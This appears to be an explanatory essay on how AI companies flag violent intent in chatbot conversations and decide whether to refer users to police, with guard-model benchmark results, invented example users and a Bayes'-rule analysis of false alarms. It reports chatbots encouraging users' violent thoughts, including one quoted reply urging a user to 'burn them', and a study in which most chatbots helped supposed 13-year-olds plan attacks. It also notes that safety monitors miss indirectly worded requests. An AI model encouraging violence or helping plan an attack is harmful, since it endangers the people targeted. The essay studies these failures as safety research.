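AI companies mostly write rules about what users may do with the product. OpenAI's usage policies cover threats, intimidation, harassment, terrorism or violence, weapons development and the destruction of property, among other things. They do not list fixation, desperation or admiration for a past killer, and banning a person for being desperate would make little sense. According to the security company Malwarebytes (2026), the Tumbler Ridge account was reportedly flagged for "furtherance of violent activities". That label describes a use of ChatGPT and does not indicate how dangerous the user was.

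Users can read content rules in advance, reviewers can check a text against them, and someone who appeals can argue that he did not do what the rule forbids. A judgement about what someone might do next month is much harder to appeal, and it requires information a company seldom has. Almond and her co-authors recommend interviews with the person and with people who see him often, along with records such as police reports.

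But the rules can miss an attacker who asks only permitted questions and catch a harmless teenager who asks for a bomb recipe on a dare. Much violent language in chats is diffuse and names no target (Fortune, 2026), so it may fit neither a specific ban nor the definition of leakage. OpenAI's reviewers consider whether the activity breaks a policy "and/or" indicates that the user may carry out violence. The second judgment is a threat assessment, which they make mainly from a transcript.

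### Four invented users

Content rules can penalize a user more harshly than her risk of violence warrants. Suppose Helen, who is writing a crime novel, asks ChatGPT for a chapter narrated by a nurse who murders patients, and then asks which drug and what dose would escape notice. Content rules allow the chapter but prohibit naming the drug and dose, because that information would work just as well outside the book. If she keeps rephrasing the question, she may get a flag and perhaps a ban. A threat assessor would attribute the planning and grievance to the nurse and see no cause for concern in Helen herself, unless the victim had the name of Helen's own mother-in-law and took the same medicines.

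Craig's girlfriend left him in March. He writes about her every night, asks for help with a message saying that she will regret it, and adds that he will kill her and then himself. The message breaks the rules on threats and harassment. An assessor would note fixation and leakage, possibly last resort, and a direct threat if he sends the message. A direct threat deserves more weight here than it would before an attack on strangers, since Meloy and O'Toole report that direct threats predict violence better the closer the relationship. Rumpf and colleagues reviewed 47 publications on partner homicide. In those that reported the relevant behaviour, killers had expressed or threatened an intent to kill in 20% to 74% of cases and disclosed suicidal intent in 12% to 63%. But far fewer than 1% of cases of partner violence end in a death. Craig's case would require action under both schemes, but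 the assessor would also want to ask his ex-girlfriend whether he has ever choked her or threatened her with a weapon.

Jonas, who is 16, asks about the 1999 Columbine school shooting almost every day. He knows what the attackers wore and what they wrote in their diaries, but he never asks how to get a gun. Historical questions break no rule, so a content-based system should not flag him. An assessor would see a possible fixation and would look for identification with the killers, which all nine German attackers showed but only three of the 31 other students did. The assessor would check whether Jonas writes about the killers as "they" or has begun to write as one of them. He might be a true-crime fan or a boy frightened by a recent lockdown drill at his school. The assessor would not call him dangerous on this evidence, but would want someone who knows him to talk to him.

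The fourth user reveals nothing about himself, expresses no anger and mentions no cause. Over ten days he asks when a certain synagogue is busiest, where its doors are, how quickly the police would arrive and what kinds of bullet body armour stops. Bowers did similar research online, choosing a Saturday morning from the synagogue's own calendar and looking for pictures of the interior. Each question alone could pass under content rules, but a reviewer who read them together might decide that they amounted to planning. A threat assessor would suspect pathway behaviour, one of the best-supported of the eight signs, but would have no grievance or stated intent to confirm it. A volunteer who guards the synagogue could also ask all four questions. A call to the congregation might establish within minutes whether the user is such a volunteer, while the chat alone could leave both the reviewer and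 the assessor unsure.

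## How software flags conversations

A reviewer would see the four questions about the synagogue only if software had flagged them first. OpenAI names the kinds of tools it uses but not the models or their settings. The closest public evidence comes from guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Researchers can download and test many of them.

| Method | Input | Output | Relative cost | Typical failure |
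|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The words of one message | Match or no match | Almost nothing | Flags jokes and quotations, misses threats in ordinary words |
| Hash-matching | An uploaded file | Match or no match with a known file | Very low | Misses anything new |
| Classifier | One message, or a message and its reply | A verdict or score, sometimes with a category | Low | Reacts to violent language regardless of who uses it and why |
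| Reasoning model with a written policy | The policy and the conversation | Reasons, a verdict and category codes | Usually higher, and slower | Gives different verdicts when the policy's wording changes |
| Signals combined over time | Many messages, chats or accounts | A summary, a risk score or a link between accounts | Highest, because the company must store and compare records | Loses old signs, or links two different people |

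### Blocklists and hash-matching

A blocklist is a list of words or phrases that trigger a flag. Checking a message against the list takes so little computing that a company can check every message, but the check ignores context. An entry for "kill" would flag a message from a man who writes that his knees are killing him, but would miss one from Martin, the invented warehouse worker, who writes that his supervisor "won't see it coming".

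*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compares a list of hostile words with the labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier on 1.5 million messages from real users. Of the messages that at least one method flagged, both flagged only about 7%. The results differed partly because the list targeted hostility towards the chatbot, while the classifier also covered other kinds of harmful content. Even so, a company that replaced one method with the other would read a largely different set of messages.

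Hash-matching could recognise a copy of an earlier attacker's video or manifesto, but not a new manifesto written by the user. Someone researching terrorism might also upload a file that matches.

### Classifiers

Developers train a classifier on a large set of labelled examples. Many classifiers then score each new message, and the company sets the threshold at which a message is flagged. A lower threshold flags more dangerous messages but also more harmless ones.

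Llama Guard, from Meta, takes a user's message, with or without the chatbot's reply, and labels it safe or unsafe, adding a code for the type of harm if it's unsafe. One of its categories is violent crimes, which in Llama Guard 4 includes violence towards people or animals, according to the policy text in *CourtGuard* (2026). WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused it, and whether the reply is harmful. It doesn't name the type of harm, so a company using it would need another tool to distinguish a threat of murder from a request for help with fraud.

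### Reasoning models with a written policy

A classifier's categories come from its training, so changing them usually requires retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the rules as part of its input, so a company could add a rule about fixation on a former partner and apply it the same day. In the set-up that *CourtGuard* describes, researchers gave the model a detailed safety policy and an exchange between a user and a chatbot. The model wrote out its reasoning, then gave a 0 for safe or a 1 for unsafe, with codes for the categories that applied.

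How accurately a general-purpose model sorts messages depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested models on the same 1,400 messages with different instructions. GPT-5.2 sorted 93.9% correctly with a very short instruction and 86.1% with a longer one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer instruction, improving from 74.5% to 84.5%.

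Very detailed rules can make the verdicts more consistent. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote a separate rulebook for each type of harm, with worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. The harassment rulebook was more than 300 lines long. Compared with one-paragraph definitions, the rulebooks reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57, though models that agree can still all be wrong. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard performed about as well as much larger models on most of these tasks. The tests covered harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, so the benefit for violence is still a guess.

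Because reasoning takes longer, a company might run faster tools on every message and send only the flagged ones to a reasoning model. As with human review, this would remove many false positives but could not catch messages the faster tools had missed.

### Signals across messages and chats

Software might not flag Martin's complaint letter, his story about the car park or his question about police response times if it checks each one separately. It can connect them only if it has a record of what came before.

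OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one such record, which it calls a safety summary. After a worrying exchange, a model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note. ChatGPT can use the note in a later chat if a serious safety concern makes it relevant. In Martin's case, a note about his anger at the supervisor could change how ChatGPT answers a question about shift times in a new conversation. OpenAI presents the summaries as a way to make ChatGPT's replies safer and does not mention giving them to human reviewers.

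In OpenAI's own tests on harm to others, safe responses improved by 16% in long single conversations. They improved by 52% across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell how many unsafe replies remained. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in one could affect a user's later chats.

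OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited but unspecified time. The limit protects users from having a single bad night on record for years. But the attack came eight months after the shooting scenarios in Jesse Van Rootselaar's first account, and a summary kept for only a few weeks would have been deleted long before the attack.

### Test scores for violence

Waibl and colleagues tested 24 systems on single messages. Of these messages, 100 concerned physical harm, a category that covers violence, weapons and instructions for injuring people, and 300 were harmless everyday requests. The table gives the results for the three guard models and for omni-moderation, a free classifier that OpenAI offers to developers.

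| System | Recall, physical harm (95% interval) | Recall, all types of harm | Harmless messages flagged | Seconds per message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.4% (90–98) | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| WildGuard | 95.0% (89–98) | 92.5% | 0.3% | 0.17 |
| omni-moderation | 95.0% (89–98) | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 87.0% (79–92) | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |

All four systems did better on physical harm than on harmful messages in general. The physical harm category had only 100 prompts, so a gap of a point or two means little. The reasoning model took about three times as long as WildGuard. When each system handled one message at a time, the reasoning model cost about 8 cents per thousand messages, compared with 11 cents for WildGuard. Processing messages in batches cut WildGuard's cost to about a fifth of a cent per thousand.

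Waibl and colleagues do not publish precision for violence. Precision calculated from their overall figures is above 99% for all four systems, but almost four-fifths of the test messages were harmful. Precision would be far lower in ordinary traffic, where violent intent is very rare.

High precision can also be a sign that a system flags very little, as *TRACE* (2026) points out. Google's ShieldGemma-2B flagged none of the 300 harmless messages in the BELLS-O test but caught only 52% of the messages about physical harm.

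The harmless messages were also easy to classify, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports averages over several sets of test questions and all types of harm. In those tests, WildGuard wrongly flagged 13.1% of harmless items, compared with 0.3% in BELLS-O, and missed 10.9% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 4.8% of harmless items but missed 34.5% of harmful ones. General-purpose language models wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. A company that chose its software from the BELLS-O figures alone could find that it makes many more errors with real users than expected.

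### Harmful requests and violent intent

One of the physical-harm prompts in the BELLS-O test asks how to break someone's eardrum. A guard model scores a point for flagging it, whether the person asking would be an abusive husband, a novelist or a worried boxer. For each type of harm, the researchers generally wrote 30 prompts themselves, took 40 from older collections and generated 30 with a language model. Most of the prompts never came from a user, and the test contains no information about what any user did next. A perfect score would therefore show that a system recognises dangerous requests, but not that it can tell a future attacker from anyone else.

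Berlin and Swanda distinguish harmful intent, an attempt to cause or obtain harm, from harmful content, which is harmful material that appears in the conversation. They argue that earlier guard models combine the two. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague shows intent even if the chatbot refuses, while a request to summarize an online discussion may return abusive content that the user didn't want. Recording intent and content separately would let a reviewer see at once whether violent material came from the user or the chatbot.

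But even this kind of intent mostly concerns what the user wants from the conversation. Van Rootselaar requested nothing when she wrote that she thought about doing bad things but hadn't done them. Her message would be a poor fit for a test built from harmful requests, though a threat assessor would want to read it.

Measuring violent intent would require chats from people who went on to attack someone and chats from similar people who did not. None of these guard-model tests uses such data. Attacks are rare, and companies and courts control most of the relevant logs.

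### The chat logs of 19 users with delusions

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations, some of which included talk of killing people. They collected logs from 19 people whose use of chatbots had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. Some responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking. One user, who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that its employees had to die.

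The researchers could not label so many messages by hand. They drew up 28 codes, such as romantic interest, delusional beliefs and violent thoughts, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score messages from 0 to 10 on each relevant code. The model received each message along with the three before it. For violence and self-harm, only a score of 9 or 10 counted.

To check the tool, members of the team labelled 560 messages without seeing its labels, with three people judging each message. The tool's labels matched the majority's 77.9% of the time. The tool had already flagged half of these messages. The researchers drew the other half at random, so it better reflects ordinary use. In that random half, precision was 39% and recall was 76% across all 28 codes.

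Two researchers read every message that the tool had flagged for violent thoughts. Even with a strict cut-off, they confirmed only 82 of 133, a precision of 62%, compared with 69 of 81, or 85%, for suicidal thoughts. Some of the confirmed messages may not be relevant to the police, because the definition of violent thoughts includes a parent's plan to spank a child. Recall for violent thoughts is unknown, because the team checked only ten random messages for them and found none.

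The paper gives conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts: a third of cases in the introduction and a chart caption, but 17% in the results section. The same caption gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence, so the authors may have mixed up the two numbers. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because when human raters checked ten messages that the tool had marked as facilitating violence, they agreed with three.

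In one disturbing exchange, a user blamed an AI company for killing his AI girlfriend and said he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

These 19 people are not typical users, and most never made violence the main subject of their chats. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review.

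### Fiction, slang, other languages and slow change

Fiction is hard to classify, even for researchers who have planned for it. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to separate roleplay from sincere statements and still found mistakes. In one, the tool marked a passage about blowing up "fake worlds for fun" as encouragement of real violence, as did one of the three human raters. A conversation can also shift from fiction to sincere belief, as it did for one participant who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

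A written policy can exclude fiction that has no real target. Berlin and Swanda's policy did, and this was one of the rules that reduced disagreement between their models. Human labellers had trouble following the policy and flagged death threats even when there was no identifiable victim. A similar rule for violence would keep Helen, the invented crime writer, from being flagged. It might also have excluded the shooting scenarios in the Tumbler Ridge account, if they named no real person or place.

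Slang and figures of speech cause both false alarms and missed threats. A teenager who says he will murder his brother for eating the last slice of pizza may be flagged, while a real threat in local slang may not. Software that monitors pupils' school accounts has to deal with the same language. Blocklists can also miss misspelled words. The user who believed in an AI genocide wrote that the people responsible "should ide", which an entry for "die" would not match.

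In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that guard models, including Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, catch blunt requests far better than indirect ones. Many people write indirectly out of shame or habit, but others do it to avoid detection, so the users who most want to hide may be among the hardest to find.

A guard model that works well in English may fail almost completely in another language. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a test of Arabic text, Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4% of unsafe chatbot replies, PolyGuard caught 6.7%, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 89.0%. A majority vote of the three caught only 28.5%, because the two weaker models could outvote the stronger one. The test measured chatbot replies, not users' messages, but a company that relied on Llama Guard 4 could reasonably expect it to miss more warnings from Arabic speakers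 than from English speakers.

Slow change over weeks is perhaps the hardest problem. A man who writes about his former wife with slightly more anger each night may never send a message that differs much from the previous night's. BELLS-O includes only single-turn conversations, and Moore and colleagues' tool looked back only three messages. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) tests whether software can detect chatbot replies that gradually and implicitly make a user's emotional state worse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.59 and the best version of the paper's own method scored 0.67. These tests concern the chatbot's side of the conversation, and a user's drift towards violence could be easier or harder to detect. Still, they give little reason to think that a tool for judging single messages will detect gradual change.

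### Automatic responses

Software can also act before an employee reads the conversation. In 2025, OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations from some of its models to others that it considered safer. It can also warn users that they may have broken its rules and tell them the possible consequences.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced stronger measures that it said would begin rolling out within weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when asked for information that someone could misuse. OpenAI is working to apply the same limits to users it believes are under 18, even without warning signs. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. This would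 affect a history teacher as well as Jonas, the invented 16-year-old who asks about Columbine every day.

Giving more cautious answers is the mildest response and probably the easiest to justify on weak evidence. If the software is wrong about Martin, he loses a few details he could look up elsewhere. No stranger reads his chat and nobody calls the police. But he may not learn why the answers have changed, and so may not know there is anything to complain about.

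OpenAI plans to take the more drastic step of ending a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence. It may temporarily pause an account after ending several of the user's chats, and it is working on a way to alert parents when it pauses a teenager's account.

Ending a conversation stops the chatbot from reinforcing a user's fantasy, which matters if the exchanges in the Tumbler Ridge complaints are typical. But it can also cut off someone who was trying to calm down, and a person planning an attack learns that the software has detected something. A pause, unlike a ban, leaves the account in place, so the company may be able to see what the user writes after the pause.

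Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI has not defined the warning signs or said how many chats it has ended and accounts it has paused. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the new measures affect a few hundred people or a few million.

To find banned users who return, a company can compare a new account's device, payment details, phone number or pattern of use with those of closed accounts. Matching on the device alone might have caught Van Rootselaar's second account, but people share computers in families, libraries and hostels. If the software wrongly links two accounts, the second user may lose access because of violent messages someone else wrote.

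## How reviewers decide whether to report

After software flags a conversation, OpenAI's staff decide whether the user is dangerous enough to report to the police. Part of their current process dates from January 2025, when a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel. The explosion injured seven people. After the police named Livelsberger, an OpenAI investigator searched for and found his ChatGPT account. Five days before the explosion, he had asked where to get explosives along his route and which phones worked without personal details. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, OpenAI then set up a channel called AutoInvestigator on its internal messaging platform. Software posts an alert there when a user's activity seems to be becoming more frightening.

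### What the reviewers have to work with

Reviewers can dismiss or escalate a flagged case, and OpenAI also lets them "deprioritize" one that looks low-risk, which presumably moves it down a queue. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to search. If the team is that far behind, a case that a reviewer wrongly deprioritizes could go unread until after an attack.

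Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that judging the urgency of a threat requires researching where the user lives, what they have posted on other platforms, and whether they seem able to carry it out. OpenAI promises "additional context" for escalated cases but does not say whether this includes information from outside ChatGPT. An investigator might learn more about Martin, the invented warehouse worker, from a public photo of his supervisor's car than from another week of chats. But to find the photo, a company employee would have to search through his online activity, when he may only have asked for a short story.

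OpenAI's investigators assess the overall risk with "structured criteria", which the company does not list. They could resemble the warning behaviours that threat assessors use, or be a points score. Either would make reviewers more consistent, since everyone would answer the same questions about each user. But if one question is whether Martin owns a weapon, the reviewer will usually have to answer "unknown".

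Outside experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement helped OpenAI refine its criteria, O'Leary wrote, and mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She did not mention law enforcement experts helping with individual cases. A former detective would know what a local police force can do with a name and an email address, though a psychiatrist may be better at telling a delusion from a threat. Zadig and some of his colleagues at Yahoo have worked in law enforcement.

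OpenAI's public accounts don't make clear who makes the final decision to report. New lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge allege that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. Whether or not the allegation is true, people who look after a company's image have an obvious conflict of interest in deciding whether to alert the police, and OpenAI could easily publish a rule excluding them from that decision.

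### The wording of the threshold

OpenAI has described its referral threshold in several ways:

| Date | Standard for contacting the police |
|---|---|
| June 2025, as O'Leary later described it | "Credible and imminent planning" |
| August 2025 | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others |
| February 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk", even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing |
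| April 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with the same flexibility |

The change from "planning" to "risk" may matter more than any of the adjectives, because a reviewer can look for planning in the text but must judge risk by estimating what the user will do later. However, press reports also used "risk" for the older standard, so OpenAI may not have chosen these nouns carefully.

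An "imminent" attack is ordinarily one that is about to happen, but O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. Either "imminent" now covers dangers many months away, or reviewers need much less evidence that an attack is near. OpenAI's April wording suggests the latter, because it lets reviewers act on a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence", which is a much weaker standard than finding that violence is imminent. OpenAI does not say how many hours or days count as imminent, so one reviewer could apply the rule only to attacks expected this weekend and another to any expected this year.

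A threat can be "credible" because the user seems to mean it or because he seems able to carry it out. A chat offers some evidence of intent and very little of ability. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that a real threat is in some ways easier to recognise in a chat than in a search query, because the user writes so much more. But Marple mentioned people who could fool a reviewer, such as fiction writers, and researchers who invent convincing threats to see how a chatbot handles them. A real attacker may sound much less alarming. In the questions the newspaper quoted, Livelsberger asked about supplies and did not threaten anyone.

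The words "serious physical harm" exclude a man who plans to slap his brother, even if he plans to do it soon. They also exclude one who plans to burn down a barn, unless somebody might be inside. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote only of "harm to others" when it described referrals, but its reviewers escalate cases that show signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm", so a minor assault should still drop out before anyone considers a referral. The treatment of serious harm that isn't physical, such as months of stalking, is less clear. OpenAI cited two news reports in October as evidence that its referrals help, one of which concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida, according to Rijo.

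No outside body approved any of these versions. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) notes that the changes are voluntary and the company can reverse them at any time. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI's commitments "do not go far enough".

### Martin's case under both versions

O'Leary's letter implies that reviewers used to expect a user to reveal a target, a means and a time, though she does not say whether a case needed all three. Martin has revealed a target, his supervisor. He has only partly revealed a time, since he knows when the man's shift ends but has not named a day. He has not mentioned a weapon. A reviewer who insisted on all three would ban Martin for breaking the rules but not report him to the police.

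Under the flexible criteria, the lack of a weapon no longer rules out a referral. The reviewer can consider Martin's three weeks of resentment, his question about how quickly the police reach the industrial estate, and his remark that the supervisor "won't see it coming". Martin may still be harmless, but the next shift could end tonight, and a referral seems justified.

If Martin had written only the letter of complaint and asked for the story about the car park, neither version of the criteria should lead to a referral. The decision is harder if he writes that somebody is going to get hurt if things go on like this, but mentions no supervisor or shift. The older criteria would rule out a referral. Under the newer ones, one reviewer might see a potential risk and another might see a tired man who has lost his job. OpenAI has accepted less predictable decisions to catch people who keep part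 of their plan to themselves. Livelsberger was apparently one of them, since the questions quoted from his chats reveal the means but no target or date.

### What other companies disclose

Anthropic also reports users, but Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, found no public description of who decides, how fast, or by what standard. Anthropic does promise in its usage policy to report sexual abuse of children (quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*).

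| Company | Public standard for reporting violent intent | Public count of referrals for violence | Help or alerts short of the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | More than 200 in July–September 2026 | Crisis lines, alerts to linked parents, trusted contacts (announced April 2026) |
| Anthropic | No published threshold, according to Brinsa | None in its transparency figures | Crisis lines |
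| Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Character.AI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Police records give some idea of Anthropic's practice. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) describes a San Francisco Standard investigation that found at least nine reports to the city's police in 2026 about threats to Anthropic's executives and employees. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or the company's customer support service. Anthropic gave the police those users' identifying details, including names, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its security staff doubted the threat.

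On 29 July, a user told Claude they would bomb Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic went to the police the next day, and its analyst told them the threat did not seem credible because no attack had occurred. In June, a man in Oklahoma who could not get a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic employee ran a background check, found a history of violent crime and judged the threat credible, although the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man says he still has his account.

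On a Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. According to Brinsa, the company notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The employee who spoke to them wanted a record of the incident and was not worried for his own safety.

If OpenAI's reviewers agreed with Anthropic's analyst, OpenAI's wording would exclude at least the bomb threat. Anthropic has good reasons to be cautious about threats to its own staff, whom it has a duty to protect, but its users cannot tell whether it would report the same words about a stranger's office. It does report some threats to outsiders. For example, a Florida woman told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic reported her threats, and she now faces a felony charge.

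On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to AI companies, including all those in the table (X received the letter for xAI). They asked the companies to publish their firearm safety policies in one place, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They also complained that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others.

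### OpenAI's count of referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in three months, or a little over two a day. If ChatGPT still had the 800 million weekly users that The Star mentions, that is about one referral for every four million users. Governments request user data from OpenAI about twice as often, with 794 requests in the first half of 2026, or roughly 400 a quarter. Of those 794 requests, 620 did not ask for the content of conversations.

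OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Its post does not break down the total by country, threat or outcome. It also does not give the number of users or conversations involved, so two referrals might concern the same person.

The most useful missing figure is the number of cases that senior investigators examined but did not refer. If they examined 250 cases in total, they referred most of them, and earlier reviewers did nearly all the selecting. If they examined 20,000, most of the selecting happened when they applied the referral threshold, so its wording matters a great deal.

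There is also no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the flexible criteria increased referrals. The first Community Safety Report may not help much, because it will cover July to December 2026 and OpenAI had already changed the criteria by February.

### Parents, trusted contacts and crisis services

A company can also contact someone other than the police. OpenAI may notify a parent by email, text message or push notification if its software and reviewers find possible signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats. Parents cannot read the conversations and receive only the information they need to help keep the teenager safe. They also get an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence.

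All of this depends on a parent having linked the two accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves users into a teen version if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. That may identify Jonas, the invented 16-year-old who asks about Columbine, as a teenager, but it does not give OpenAI his mother's phone number.

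A parent can act on evidence too weak to justify a police visit, by locking away a gun or asking what is going on. An alert is riskier when the parent is the target, or when a violent father is the reason for the child's anger. A mother who gets only a brief message designed to protect the teenager might not realize that she is in danger herself.

In April 2026 OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user might need extra support. The feature relies on the user's cooperation, so someone planning an attack can avoid it by not naming anyone. Craig, the invented man who threatens his former girlfriend, might have named her as his contact while they were together, and a notification that he needs support could lead her to visit him.

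Crisis lines carry less risk but depend even more on the user. In the bomb-threat case, Claude offered a suicide helpline to someone who had just written "I'm not in crisis". The prosecutors suggested using mental health crisis teams instead of the police for serious threats. Unlike a helpline, such a team could go to the user. But Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, notes in discussing suicide prevention that some users don't want a chatbot to hand them over to a person at all.

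Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on whether a chatbot should keep talking to a dangerous user. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end abusive chats, it told them not to use it if the user might be at imminent risk of harming someone, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*. OpenAI plans to end chats in which a user fixates on violence. Anthropic's approach gives the chatbot more time to calm the user, which helps only if the chatbot is good at it.

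### Should companies report more?

Marple thinks the police, rather than company employees, should decide which threats are credible enough to investigate. Officers can look up earlier complaints and talk to the target, so they can correct some of a reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly decides against a referral, nobody outside the company can correct that mistake. Zadig thinks reviewers should act on a threat even if the user may not have been serious, because they cannot see what is happening offline.

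Mike German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, replies that more reports might overwhelm the police, who can do little with a report that isn't "timely, relevant and actionable". A lower threshold would mostly add weaker reports, because the strongest cases already meet the higher one. OpenAI has also pointed out that a police interrogation is distressing even when it leads to no further action. In *The chatbot murder guide* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reposted from Al Jazeera), the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez warns that a low threshold for flagging could catch someone who is writing a murder story. A human reviewer can clear the writer, but is less likely to if the company's rule is to report when in doubt.

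A high threshold also protects people who use a chatbot to talk about thoughts they are ashamed of and will never act on. If they expect a visit from the police, they may stop talking or switch to a model on their own computer, where no one will see warning signs. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* raises the possibility that a duty to act on worrying content would lead companies to monitor less, so that they know less. This objection applies more to a legal duty than to a company lowering its own threshold.

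Leaving the threshold high is a problem because it benefits the company. Marple said OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that made its technology look bad, since a chatbot may have supplied useful ideas for an attack. Such evidence could be common. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys in late 2025 found that eight of ten popular chatbots would help plan an attack. The files that reached the police in Florida and Brazil apparently left out ChatGPT's replies. The omission may have an innocent explanation, but it is what one would expect if Marple is right.

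The harm from a mistaken report depends a lot on whether the police can check it without confronting the user. In Martin's case they can telephone the supervisor, so a mistake may do him little harm. If a user names nobody, the police have no one to telephone, and OpenAI's flexible criteria allow more of these reports by dropping the expectation of a stated target. Officers can still search their own records, which in Tumbler Ridge would have shown the seized guns. A lower threshold would be much easier to defend if a weak report led only to a records search, but once a company has sent a report, it can't control whether officers search their records or send a patrol car.

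## Why rare violence produces many false alarms

Lowering the referral threshold would send the police more reports about harmless people, possibly very many more, because so few users are planning violence. Even software that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users will flag far more harmless users than attackers.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the chance that a flagged user is dangerous. In words, it is the number of violent users whom the software flags, divided by the number of all users whom it flags. In symbols, with V standing for a user who is planning violence:

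P(V | flag) = P(flag | V) × P(V) / [P(flag | V) × P(V) + P(flag | not V) × P(not V)]

P(V) is the base rate. P(flag | V), the probability of a flag if the user is violent, is recall. P(flag | not V) is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless users whom the software flags. The result, P(V | flag), is precision. Recall and precision are easy to confuse. If software flags 90% of attackers, a flagged user does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being an attacker.

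Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rewrites the rule with a likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate. The odds of violence after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If 1% of a group will be violent, the ratio must be 99 for a flag to be right half the time.

### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning an attack. Software catches 90% of the 500 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Reviewers then keep 80% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

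| | Planning an attack | Harmless | Share planning an attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All users | 500 | 499,999,500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 450 | about 500,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Kept after review | 360 | about 5,000 | about 1 in 15 |

The reviewers discard 99% of the false flags, but 14 of every 15 people they would report are harmless. The company also misses 140 attackers, because the software fails to flag 50 and the reviewers dismiss another 90. The software has a likelihood ratio of 900 and the reviewers have one of 80, for a combined ratio of 72,000. With a base rate of one in a million, the combined ratio would have to be about a million for half of the people reported to be attackers.

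The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Attackers kept | Harmless people kept | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 360 | 5,000 | 6.7% |
| 5,000 users are planning an attack | 3,600 | 5,000 | 42% |
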